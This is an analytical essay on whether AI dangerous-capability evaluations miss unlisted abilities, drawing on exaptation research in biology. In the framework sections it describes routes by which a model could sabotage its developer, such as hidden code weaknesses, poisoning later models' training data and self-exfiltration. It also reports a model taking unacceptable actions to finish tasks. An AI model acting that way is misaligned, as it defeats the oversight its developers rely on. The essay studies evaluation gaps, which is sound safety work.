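# Do AI capability evaluations miss new kinds of advantage? Evidence from exaptation and key innovations

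## What would it mean for an evaluation to miss a new kind of advantage?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would help cause severe harm. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, mostly on large language models and usually before a model's release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the common subjects: computer attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, and acting without human control. Evaluators test for these because people already know how they could lead to disaster. An axis of advantage is any dimension of ability on which a model could outdo people or other systems, and there might be some that nobody has thought to measure. Evolutionary biologists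 know a similar problem. Traits that natural selection shaped for one use have later served very different ones, and some new traits opened up a new way of life to the animals and plants that had them.

### Capabilities, and what a test can establish

A capability is something a system reliably does when it tries. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. This use of "tries" does not imply a will. One good performance does not show a capability, because the system may have been lucky or may have memorized the answer. A program that prints "Paris" in reply to every question gets the capital of France right but cannot name any other capital. One bad performance does not show much either, because the prompt may have confused the model or the task may have needed a calculator that the tester did not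 supply.

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance, for example through better prompts, tools, extra computing time or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts tools, settings, query limits and the type of access among the conditions of any result. So "the model cannot do this" only means that the model did not do it with these tools and this budget. The paper also quotes a definition under which a capability evaluation should cover a system's unplanned and emerging abilities as well as its planned ones, which is hard to do with a list written in advance.

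Whether a model counts as able to do a task depends on how reliably it must succeed. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 128 failures in 128 attempts, the true success rate could therefore still be about 2.3 percent, which is the cutoff that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses for treating a task as out of a model's reach. A person who can check the results and try again has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is about 90 percent for *p* = 0.023 and *k* = 100. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) calls this chance "capability" and the single-attempt rate "accuracy". The single-attempt rate is the better standard for most purposes, since even a generator of random letters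 can write anything given enough tries. But the chance of at least one success matters to someone who can make and check many attempts quickly, such as a thief with a fast computer.

Average scores blur the difference between how many tasks a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A steady model solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four. An erratic model solves nine of the tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. The two models can have similar average scores even though the erratic one can solve three more tasks.

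The words "pass" and "fail" can be confusing here, because a model that fails the tasks passes as safe. Success at a task is much stronger evidence that the model has an ability than failure is evidence that it doesn't. Suppose testers would elicit the ability with probability *q* if the model had it, and a model without it would almost never succeed. One success then nearly settles the matter, while a failure only multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − *q*. Those odds fall tenfold if *q* is 0.9 but only by a fifth if *q* is 0.2, and testers seldom know *q*.

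Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue more strongly that evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, even when the model fails. Their best evidence comes from computer security. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, the now long-outdated model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the unchanged model better scaffolding, which is software that supplies a model with tools and a way of working. The figure rose to 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several.

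Both halves of their claim need qualifying. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that test questions leak into training data, so a system can excel on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. A success therefore sets a firm lower bound on ability at the task itself, but a less firm one on the real-world ability the task stands in for. As for failures, most decisions about misuse don't require a strict upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that, against human attackers, evaluators need only elicit more ability from a model than the attackers could. If a well-equipped team works hard and elicits nothing, that is some evidence that attackers would fail too, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current teams meet that standard. They don't extend this reassurance to a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities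 that no human had managed to elicit.

### Adaptation, exaptation and key innovation

The biological vocabulary comes largely from *Exaptation*, a paper by two paleontologists, Gould and Vrba (1982). Biologists had used "adaptation" both for traits that natural selection shaped for their current function and for any trait that is useful now. Gould and Vrba reserved the word for the first kind. An exaptation is a useful trait that "evolved for other usages (or for no function at all)" and that organisms later put to its present use. Their opening example comes from Darwin. The unfused seams in a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles have the same seams and only have to get out of an egg, so birth cannot be why the seams arose.

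Feathers are the standard example. Gould and Vrba described, without endorsing it, a common scenario in which feathers first kept an animal warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and those arms later made flight possible. They added that if birds descended from a small, running, feathered dinosaur, then early feathers were not adaptations for flight. Live Science's *Exaptation* reports that the earliest feathers did belong to dinosaurs that could not fly. Similarly, two of the three small bones in the mammalian middle ear, the hammer and the anvil, descend from bones that formed the jaw joint in the ancestors of mammals, and they now carry sound toward the inner ear. In such cases selection then modifies the trait for its new job, so a modern wing is a mixture of exaptation and later adaptation.

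Some biologists think the distinction between adaptation and exaptation is empty. "Nothing was ever designed for what it is currently used for", Greger Larson of Durham University told Quanta Magazine's *Evolution as Opportunist*, and if that is right, every trait is an exaptation. Joe Thornton, a molecular evolutionary biologist, answered in the same article that the distinction depends on whether selection acted for the use in question. He would call it an adaptation if new mutations enable an enzyme to break down a pesticide in the environment, and an exaptation if a hormone that regulated one process comes to regulate another. His answer seems right in principle, but it helps only where someone can reconstruct a trait's history, which is hard for most traits. The comparison with testing rests on a less contentious point, which is that the trait existed and worked before its later use.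 A biologist who had measured how warm the first feathers kept an animal would not have measured their usefulness for flight. Gould and Vrba went further and held that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects". That is a claim about how much one use tells us about the next, and it needs separate evidence.

A key innovation is a new trait that makes a large difference to a lineage, but biologists disagree about what kind of difference counts. *In 'hot' pursuit*, a study of snakes, traces the idea to Alden Miller, who in 1949 used the term for a trait that lets organisms exploit a way of living previously closed to them. As methods for analyzing evolutionary trees improved, many biologists switched to a measure they could calculate, the diversification rate, which is the rate at which a lineage forms new species minus the rate at which its species die out. Lineages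 of the same age can differ enormously in their number of species. *Diversification in evolutionary arenas* (Nürk, Linder and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of *Amborella trichopoda*, a shrub from New Caledonia that is the only species on its branch of the flowering plants. The sister branch, which is exactly as old, holds the other 400,000 or so.

A trait can meet one definition but not the other, because a lineage may enter a new niche without producing new species any faster. The heat-sensing pits on the lips of boas and pythons are associated with living in trees and eating warm-blooded prey, and the snake study counts them as a key innovation in Miller's sense. *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, a study of the insect order that includes wasps, bees and ants, defends the rate definition as a workable first step but concedes that a delay between a trait and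 the burst of new species can hide the connection. *Key Adaptive Trait Promotes Contrasting Modes of Diversification in a Bivalve Clade* uses the rate alone, whether or not the animals changed their way of life. Miller's definition fits AI models better, because the worry there is what a new ability lets the system do, but much of the statistical evidence in biology is about rates.

### Ten tests and four ways to miss

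An invented case helps to separate the ways in which an evaluation can go wrong. A company wants to rent out a model as an office assistant, and first gives it ten tests of twenty tasks each. The tests cover:

- finding flaws in software
- exploiting those flaws
- hazardous chemistry
- hazardous biology
- copying itself to another computer
- persuading a stranger
- hiding a fact under questioning
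- working out from public pages who does what at a firm
- imitating a person's written style
- keeping a plan on schedule for several weeks

The evaluators set the alarm threshold at ten out of twenty tasks. The model solves at most eight on any test, and the company releases it as harmless.

The path to harm is invoice fraud. A criminal uses the model to learn who approves a firm's payments and which suppliers it pays, imitate one supplier's writing, and send a false invoice in the week a real one is due. This takes three of the ten skills: research on a firm, imitation of style, and scheduling.

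An *unlisted ability* is one that the evaluators built no test to detect. Suppose the model can also redraw a supplier's letterhead from a photograph. All ten tests use only text, so every score would be the same whether the model did this very well or not at all. Barnett and Thiergart think such gaps are likely because models learn from different material than people do. Their example is a language model also trained on genetic data, which might detect a biological threat that people overlook.

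An *under-elicited ability* is one that evaluators missed because they ran the right test badly. The style test gave the model one sample email and one attempt, and the model fooled its readers in eight of twenty cases. With thirty sample emails and a choice among ten drafts, it would have fooled them in seventeen. GPT-4 Turbo's 5 percent result was also a miss of this kind.

A *combined ability* appears only when several skills work together, each of which may look harmless alone. Say the model succeeds at each of the three steps for 40 percent of firms. If the successes are independent, it gets all three right for 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, of firms, which is 64 frauds in a thousand attempts. The figure is 40 percent if the same firms are easy at every step, and zero if no firm is easy at all three. The separate scores are the same in all these cases. They also leave out any help that one step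 gives another, as when the research turns up a page of the supplier's real emails for the model to copy. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that is partly competent at the component skills may pick up the missing ones from material in its prompt, and that testers cannot easily predict when it will.

A *setting-dependent ability* matters only with certain tools, users or surroundings that the test lacked. In the tests, the model had no access to email. A customer then connects it to the accounts department's mailbox, where it can read suppliers' names and due dates, and two of the three steps become trivial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists tools, users, permissions and incentives among the things benchmarks may leave out. Surroundings can also take abilities away. In one altered environment in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, all 13 models failed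 some tasks that they could do in the comparison environment. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may show only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nürk and colleagues describe the same pattern in biology, with bursts of diversification that begin when an environment arises that suits a trait a lineage already had.

These categories can overlap. A missing mailbox is poor elicitation if the evaluators could easily have supplied one, but a matter of setting if nobody had yet foreseen assistants with mailboxes. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. More effort on the same ten tests would correct the style score but would not address the letterhead, and it would reveal the fraud only if someone thought to run the three steps together.

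### What the listed tests have to do

No list of tests is complete, and it would be pointless to require evaluations to be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the gap as a remainder, made up of the abilities and behaviors that are relevant to the situations being assessed but that evaluators have not adequately characterized. Nobody can list what is in this remainder, and its existence does not prove that it contains anything dangerous.

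How unlikely do low scores on the ten tests make a high score on an eleventh, unwritten test? No tester is trying to bring out an unlisted ability, so *q* is zero and there is no direct evidence either way. Evaluators can learn about it only through its connection with the abilities on the list. Suppose one office model in ten can forge a convincing letterhead. If that skill is unrelated to the ten tests, one in ten models with ten low scores can still do it, and the evaluators have learned nothing about forgery. If forgery nearly always comes with high scores on the tests, the figure among low-scoring models might be one in a thousand, and a short list would protect against many abilities that nobody had written down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still counts how far risk decisions can rest on capability assessments as an open problem. The answer depends partly on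 how strongly abilities go together, which people can measure in living things as well as in AI models.

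## How do evaluators decide what to test, and what do they do about the rest?

Real evaluators start from a harm and work backward to the tests, whereas the company in the invented case gave no reason for choosing its ten. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for an existing model. Evaluators look for ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks to estimate how well it could carry them out, and try to get the model to do the tasks. A proxy task is a safe, gradable task that stands in for the dangerous one, because it would be irresponsible to test a model by having it build a weapon. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds protections. If it fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability, usually without stating the assumptions behind that conclusion.

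### One harm, from threat model to decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the whole procedure to chemical and biological weapons in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). It prioritizes harms that are both severe and likely, and to which AI adds something that other technology doesn't. It gives extra weight to harms that come with little warning. It deliberately keeps the list short because it expects close work on a few risks to produce safeguards that partly carry over to others. It left nuclear and radiological weapons out of this analysis because attackers lack materials more than knowledge, so a model would speed them up less. Among the remaining weapons, it puts germs that could start a pandemic first, because doing as much damage with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, and the authorities might notice the early ones.

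Anthropic also checks each scenario against history. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging, unless there are specific reasons to think AI will change the pattern. This sensibly guards against far-fetched scenarios, but an unprecedented route to harm has no history, so it gets onto the list only if somebody has already thought of a reason to include it.

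Evaluators then write a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and what the AI model would contribute. Here the attackers are individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to kill many people with a known agent. The AI model would raise novices to expert level, beyond what they could learn from the public internet. A second threat model, which Anthropic calls "inherently uncertain", covers expert-backed teams that design new weapons. Anthropic consulted outside specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, to judge where a model could help. The steps Anthropic tests include planning how to acquire a pathogen, designing the workflow, and understanding laboratory protocols.

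The proxy closest to the real harm was a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but no Claude model, and the other group had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Cheaper proxies included long virology tasks that the model did by itself and multiple-choice virology questions with images. The elicitation included removing the safeguards and giving the model five attempts at each long task. The results below are for two groups of models, which Anthropic keeps under different levels of protection. Where Anthropic had not run a test on the main model in a group, it reported another model's score.

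| Proxy | Models under stronger safeguards | Models under baseline safeguards | Threshold or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to control group | 2.53 times | 1.70 times | Threshold: 2.8 times |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.89 | 0.76 | Threshold: 0.8 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.912 | 0.635 | Threshold: 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% | 39.7% | Human experts: 22.1% |

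The proxies gave conflicting results for the stronger models, which were below the threshold on the trial and above it on the long tasks. The trial result was not clearly below the threshold, which was 2.8 times the control group's average of 25 percent, or 70 percent. The group with Claude Opus 4, the model in that trial, scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points. However, every participant made errors serious enough to make the plan fail.

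Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the danger, and put Opus 4 under stronger safeguards. These include filters that screen requests and answers in real time, and tighter protection against theft of the model. The company has since applied the same safeguards to every model with similar or greater general ability, which it judges by automated tests. It saves the expensive trial for weaker models when it is unsure whether they need the safeguards. Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the report, therefore never went through the trial. This is reasonable if the only question is which safeguards to apply, since a stronger model gets them anyway, but it means that the most realistic test was not run on the model most likely to have new abilities.

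Anthropic acknowledges that the scores establish little. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that is hard to put in writing. The tests also cover only stand-ins for the real task, which would take months. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quotes the company's August report on an unreleased model. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer registered gains in ability. According to a news story on Webull, the company now acts as though its models have crossed a threshold at which they could significantly help people seeking chemical or biological weapons. A developer that assumes this can no longer argue that its model is incapable, so its case for safety has to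 rest on the safeguards.

### What the frameworks list, and what they leave open

A developer's choice of harms usually follows a published framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current in December 2026. It has four thresholds:

- models that significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons
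- models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- models with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly sabotage an organization in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- models that automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself

The policy has no separate procedure for risks outside these four. Each risk report must explain the criteria Anthropic used to choose its threat models, which must "at a minimum" include those already listed. The report must also cover any other considerations material to the analysis. The company may therefore add a risk whenever it finds one, but the policy doesn't require anyone to look for new ones. Outside reviewers could point out an omission. The policy requires a full outside review when a report covers models that have crossed the research threshold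 and also leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review of all or part of any report, though that review may be private. The company says it is working toward making full public reviews a regular practice.

Other frameworks list different risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second tier of research categories covered abilities, such as long-range autonomy, that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to misaligned models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose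 AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also commit to a process for identifying further large-scale risks, and to open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. This provision is stronger than Anthropic's because it makes the search for other risks an obligation.

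Companies can differ on which abilities need a threshold, even when they all know about the risk, as they do with cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the company describes its Claude Mythos Preview model as very capable at cybersecurity tasks. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic addresses cyberattacks in other ways. Its usage policy prohibits them, a separate team studies how attackers use its models, and its third threshold counts hacking as one means of sabotage.

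Developers also divide each listed harm into routes, and the list of routes can have gaps too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines six routes to sabotage by the company's own models, including inserting hidden weaknesses into code, poisoning the training data of later models, and a model copying itself out of the company. Anthropic believes these six are "sufficiently representative of the risks" it means to cover. The February report had examined two more, sabotage inside other AI developers and sabotage inside governments. The April update left out routes that depend on outside use because only a small set of customers had access to the model.

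One argument, continuity with earlier models, does cover abilities that are on no list, because wide use tests a model without anyone having to design the test. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 differed only moderately from its very widely used predecessor, so large differences in ability were unlikely and experience with the old model was a guide to the new one. But the argument is weakest after a large jump in ability, when it would be most useful. By April, Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview, because the step up from Opus 4.6 was larger than the steps between earlier releases.

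### When failing the test does not rule out the harm

When a model fails a proxy task, evaluators may conclude that it can't do the harm the task stands for. That conclusion follows if any model that could do the harm could also do the proxy task, but this is a strong assumption. Barnett and Thiergart list it among the assumptions behind evaluations of existing models. Two others are that the evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm and that they have elicited the model's abilities adequately.

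Invoice fraud shows how the premise can fail. Imitating a supplier's writing seemed necessary because every route the evaluators knew required a convincing email. Suppose the model can get into the page where suppliers update their bank details and change an account number. The customer then pays the supplier's next genuine invoice into the criminal's account, without anyone having imitated the supplier. Even if the model's low score for style were accurate and ruled out the email route, it would not rule out this one.

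Evaluators can make the premise safer by choosing an easier proxy. Almost any attack that involves growing a pathogen requires someone to understand a laboratory protocol, so a model that could not read one would be of little help with that work. But capable models pass easy tests. In the February results, all of Anthropic's models beat the human experts on virology questions with images, so the company reports that score only to follow the trend. A harder proxy separates the models better, but there is a greater chance that someone who fails it could still cause the harm. Once a model passes, evaluators need to know whether the proxy is *sufficient* for the harm. The planning trial suggests that a high score was not sufficient, since all the plans contained critical errors.

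The seriousness of this problem depends on who might find the other route. As with elicitation, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about justifying the assumptions for human attackers, although a state with large resources might know routes that the evaluators don't. They see no way to justify them for models acting on their own, since a model might notice a route that people don't, or take a familiar one without using any of the tested skills. They give no example of a model that failed a proxy and then caused the harm by another route, so their argument shows that this could happen but not how common it is.

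Forecasting adds further assumptions. A developer that wants a warning before a dangerous model exists must test for precursor abilities, which are supposed to appear first. This order is plausible in some cases. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden weakness. But the warning works only if the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability, and if enough time passes between the two for someone to run the test and react. If one improvement in training produced both abilities together, there would be no such gap. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks explicitly relied on this gap.

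Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish these assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and halt development where the justification is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions takes little effort and would let others look for the missing route. A halt is a much larger demand, because Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present. Anthropic has since gone some way toward publishing its assumptions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of eight numbered claims in its case that the risk from misaligned models is low. Critics can now directly dispute that claim, which was previously only implied.

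### Testing as a lower bound

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the procedure mathematically to work out how far the danger that tests detect falls short of the actual danger. They measure danger on a single scale, *y*. The true level that AI systems have reached at time *t* is *yₜ*. The evaluators' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test has detected danger. Tests for levels above *yₜ* always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

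The quality of the tests enters through a sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), which is large at levels of danger where tests are good at detecting an ability and zero where there are no tests. Consider the stretch of the scale between some level *s* and the true level. The estimate ends up at *s* or below only if the tests miss everything in that stretch. Cut the stretch into thin slices of width d*u*. The chance of a miss in one slice is 1 − *r*(*u*)d*u*, and multiplying these chances over all the slices gives the main theorem:

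*F*(*s*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *s* up to *yₜ*.

*F*(*s*) is the probability that the estimate is no higher than *s*. It has the same role as the factor 1 − *q* in the earlier discussion of failed tests, but it depends on how much tested ground lies between *s* and the true level. The chance of noticing that systems have crossed a threshold *y\** is 1 − *F*(*y\**). *F* also determines the bias, which is the average estimate minus the true level. The bias is negative because the estimate is never too high.

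Suppose, for illustration, that danger runs from 0 to 10, with the true level at 8, an alarm threshold at 5, and a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level. The chance of detecting that systems are past the threshold is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 percent, and the estimate is on average about 2 points too low. If nobody has built tests for levels above 6, the chance of detection falls to 39 percent and the average shortfall rises to 3.9 points. Each additional point of real danger then adds a full point to the shortfall, because the estimate no longer rises. Anthropic described a similar situation in August, with models still improving but the most concrete tests no longer registering the improvement.

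Bova and colleagues conclude that testing fails in two ways: a growing bias and delays in noticing that systems have crossed a threshold. They trace both to uncertainty about how AI abilities will develop and to competition between developers, which can leave testing without enough resources or keep anyone from acting on the results. They recommend dividing investment between tests near the level that systems seem to have reached, to keep that estimate up to date, and tests for much more severe dangers, to limit how late a warning can come.

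The advice is good for known dangers, but the single scale leaves out unlisted ones. The model assumes that evaluators can order all their tests by severity. A new axis of advantage would need its own scale, where *r* is zero at every level, just as *q* is zero for an unlisted ability. *F*(*s*) would then equal 1 for every *s*, so the estimate would stay at the bottom however dangerous the system became. Bova and colleagues support the single scale by observing that more severe abilities are probably harder for AI systems to reach. That may hold within one field, such as virology, but it is doubtful across fields, because a system could reach a dangerous level in one with less effort than a harmless level in another.

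### Would it help to list harms instead of skills?

Developers have an answer to part of this. New skills may be endless, but there are far fewer ways a catastrophe could happen, so a list of harms can be nearly complete even when a list of skills cannot. A test of whether someone can cause the harm will catch any skill that helps, including one that nobody has named. Anthropic's thresholds fit this argument. The threshold for new weapons is met if a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, regardless of how the model makes up for the missing specialist.

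The idea works well for the invented company. Instead of testing ten separate skills, the evaluators could have built a mock firm with a mailbox and a payment system, and asked a tester to steal from it with the model's help. That test would reveal the combination of research, imitation and scheduling. It would also have a fair chance of revealing the forged letterhead or the changed account number, although no evaluator had thought of either. The planning trial on biological weapons was also partly open-ended, because participants could use Claude in any way they found helpful.

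The advantage is easy to lose in the later steps, though. Someone has to grade a plan on paper, usually with a rubric that gives points for the routes its writers know. An unfamiliar plan that would work might lose points for leaving out steps it doesn't need. The tests that take less work to run go back to measuring separate skills, such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences. Anthropic ran the planning trial only on weaker models, so it judged its strongest model mainly on those skill tests. A framework can therefore list harms at the top while most of the testing measures skills.

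For harm that a model causes on its own, developers can also ask whether it would try. Anthropic separately estimates the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt gets past monitoring and security. If an attempt is unlikely enough, a route to harm that evaluators missed matters less, because the model is unlikely to try it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no dangerous long-term goals, though the company had seen the model take unacceptable actions to finish difficult tasks. This reasoning doesn't apply to misuse, where a person supplies the intention and needs only the model's abilities.

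A list of harms also gives no protection against harms missing from it. Anthropic's fourth threshold comes closest to covering them. The company watches AI research in particular because faster progress there could quickly bring on all the threats it has listed "(and more)". Part of the threshold concerns the overall pace of AI progress, so it could be met without anyone knowing which abilities had improved. But progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and AI must plausibly be a substantial cause. In Anthropic's illustration, a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain in the effective scale of training would have to bring an 81-fold gain. A model could acquire a dangerous, unlisted ability well before that, during a year of ordinary progress.

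## How often does selection for one ability bring others with it?

Feathers and the bones of the middle ear show that traits can acquire new uses, but not how often they do. Biologists know these cases because the second use turned out to matter. Nobody has a list of the traits that never acquired one, so we can't calculate what fraction did. Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, argue that no number of examples could establish how often this happens.

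To measure how often selection for one ability brings others, researchers need a large set of organisms that all have that ability, chosen without regard to what else they can do, and a way to check each of them for other abilities. Nobody can do this for feathered dinosaurs, but computer models of metabolism allow something close to it. Metabolism is the network of chemical reactions that turns a cell's food into the substances the cell needs. Researchers can list the reactions in a network and calculate which foods would keep the cell alive. Real microbes also gain the ability to use new foods. When researchers let the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* evolve to grow better on the sugar xylose, it also became able to live on arabinose, which its ancestors could not use.

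### Random networks that live on glucose

Barve and Wagner started with a catalog of 5,906 reactions, nearly all the known biological reactions that they could use in a calculation. The network of the gut bacterium *E. coli* contains 1,397 of them. They changed this network one swap at a time, adding a random reaction from the catalog and then removing a random one. If a removal left the network unable to live on glucose, they put the reaction back and tried another. After 5,000 swaps, the network resembled that of *E. coli* no more than chance would explain, and they saved it. They continued until they had 500 networks, all the same size and able to live on glucose, but otherwise random.

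A network can "live on" a food if it can make all 63 building blocks of an *E. coli* cell with that food as its only source of carbon and energy. Barve and Wagner checked this with flux balance analysis, a standard method for predicting growth. In a steadily growing cell no substance piles up or runs out, so *S***v** = 0, where **v** lists the speeds of the reactions and *S* is a table of how much of each substance every reaction uses or produces. The method then finds the reaction speeds that meet this condition, stay within set limits and produce the building blocks fastest. If no set of speeds produces all of them, the network cannot live on that food.

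They then tested each of the 500 networks on 49 other foods. A network's innovation index is the number of these extra foods it can live on. The index averaged 4.86 and was at least one for 96 percent of the glucose networks. On average, two networks shared less than a third of the extra foods that either could use, and almost a quarter of pairs shared none. Across the whole sample, 44 of the 49 foods could support at least one network. The paper's summary mentions "up to 44" other foods, which is this total and not the score of any one network.

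Barve and Wagner repeated the procedure for each of the other 49 foods, producing 25,000 networks in all. Glucose was fairly ordinary, since 18 foods had a higher average index. The highest was 9.75, for acetate, and the lowest was 0.1, for deoxyadenosine, one of the building blocks of DNA. The average number of by-products varied almost a hundredfold even among these 50 abilities of the same kind, so there is no single rate at which selection for one ability brings others.

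The numbers also depend on how Barve and Wagner built the networks. A randomly added reaction often does nothing, because no other reaction supplies what it needs. When they allowed only additions that could connect to the rest of the network, the average for glucose rose from 4.86 to 20.6, although this procedure no longer sampled all networks evenly. Real cells tend to lose the genes for unused reactions, so the higher figure may be more realistic.

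### Every possible network of 51 reactions

Five hundred networks are a tiny sample of those that could exist. Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, avoided sampling by studying only central carbon metabolism, the much smaller part of the network that extracts energy and raw materials from food. Their version has 51 reactions, each either present or absent, so there are 2⁵¹ possible networks, or about 2.25 quadrillion. Hosseini, Barve and Wagner (2015), in *Exhaustive Analysis of a Genotype Space Comprising 10^15 Central Carbon Metabolisms*, had already worked out which of ten foods each of these networks could live on. Removing a reaction never enables a network to live on a new food, so if a network can't live on a food, neither can any smaller network contained in it. Shortcuts like this reduced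 the work to about a billion simulations.

Of the networks that could live on glucose, 95 percent could live on at least one of the other nine foods. The figure was 100 percent for fructose and fumarate, and above 50 percent for every other food except alpha-ketoglutarate, where it was 38 percent. Larger networks could generally use more extra foods, as in the earlier study.

The 95 percent for glucose is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from fructose, a closely related sugar. A network counts as having "at least one by-product" even if fructose is the only extra food it can live on, which would be unsurprising. Hosseini and Wagner report that 97.5 percent of glucose networks can live on fructose. (The 97.5 percent cannot be quite right if only 95 percent can live on any extra food, but the two figures are close.) Only 11.7 percent could live on malate, and fewer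 than 10 percent on any of the other seven foods.

Hosseini and Wagner tested whether by-products come only from reactions that the first ability doesn't need. They used minimal networks, which cannot lose a single reaction without losing the ability to live on the chosen food. For glucose, 154 of the 161 minimal networks could still live on another food, compared with 16 of 76 for acetate and 80 of 970 for alpha-ketoglutarate. Yet acetate networks in general had the most by-products, an average of 5.27 out of a possible nine. When Hosseini and Wagner added five reactions to the minimal acetate networks in every possible way, over 60 percent of the results could use another food, and with 17 added reactions all of them could. So some by-products, such as the ability of glucose networks to live on fructose, come with the reactions that the first ability needs, while others depend on extra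 reactions that a minimal network lacks.

By-products are also common in a model of gene regulation. In *Latent phenotypes pervade gene regulatory circuits*, Payne and Wagner (2014) examined all 16.8 million possible circuits of three genes that switch one another on and off. They defined a function as reaching a particular final pattern of active genes from a particular starting pattern. When the chosen function was to keep the starting pattern unchanged, 88 percent of the circuits that performed it also settled into some other pattern from a different start. When the function was to change the starting pattern, 61 percent did. This is weaker evidence than the metabolic results, because it counts any new pattern, whether or not a cell could use it, while the ability to live on a new food is plainly useful wherever that food is the only one available.

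### Measuring the gain in bits

The innovation index does not show how much the first ability contributed, because an extra food that almost any network could live on would count as much as one that few could. *Information Theory Can Help Quantify the Potential of New Phenotypes to Originate* (Wagner, 2020) corrects for this by comparing organisms that have the first ability with all possible organisms.

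Take every possible genotype, which here means every DNA sequence or reaction network under study. Let *p*_O be the share of them with the old ability, *p*_N the share with the new one, and *p*_ON the share with both. Specifying the new ability from scratch takes −log₂ *p*_N bits of information, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Starting from the old ability takes −log₂(*p*_ON/*p*_O) bits, because only genotypes with the old ability are still candidates. The gain is the first quantity minus the second:

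gain = log₂(*p*_ON / (*p*_O *p*_N)).

Wagner applied this to transcription factors, proteins that control genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA. Earlier experiments had tested 187 of these proteins, all from mice, for binding to each of the 65,536 possible eight-letter DNA sequences. SOX1, which is important in nervous system development, binds 1,670 of the sequences. SRY, which plays a part in sex organ development, binds 701 of those 1,670, or 42 percent. Getting from a SOX1 site to an SRY site takes −log₂ 0.42, or about 1.25 bits. From scratch it would take about 5.87 bits, since SRY binds only about 1.7 percent of all sequences. The gain is 4.62 bits, so a SOX1 site is about 25 times as likely as a random sequence to be an SRY site. The two proteins belong to the same family, and Wagner found some of the largest gains within families.

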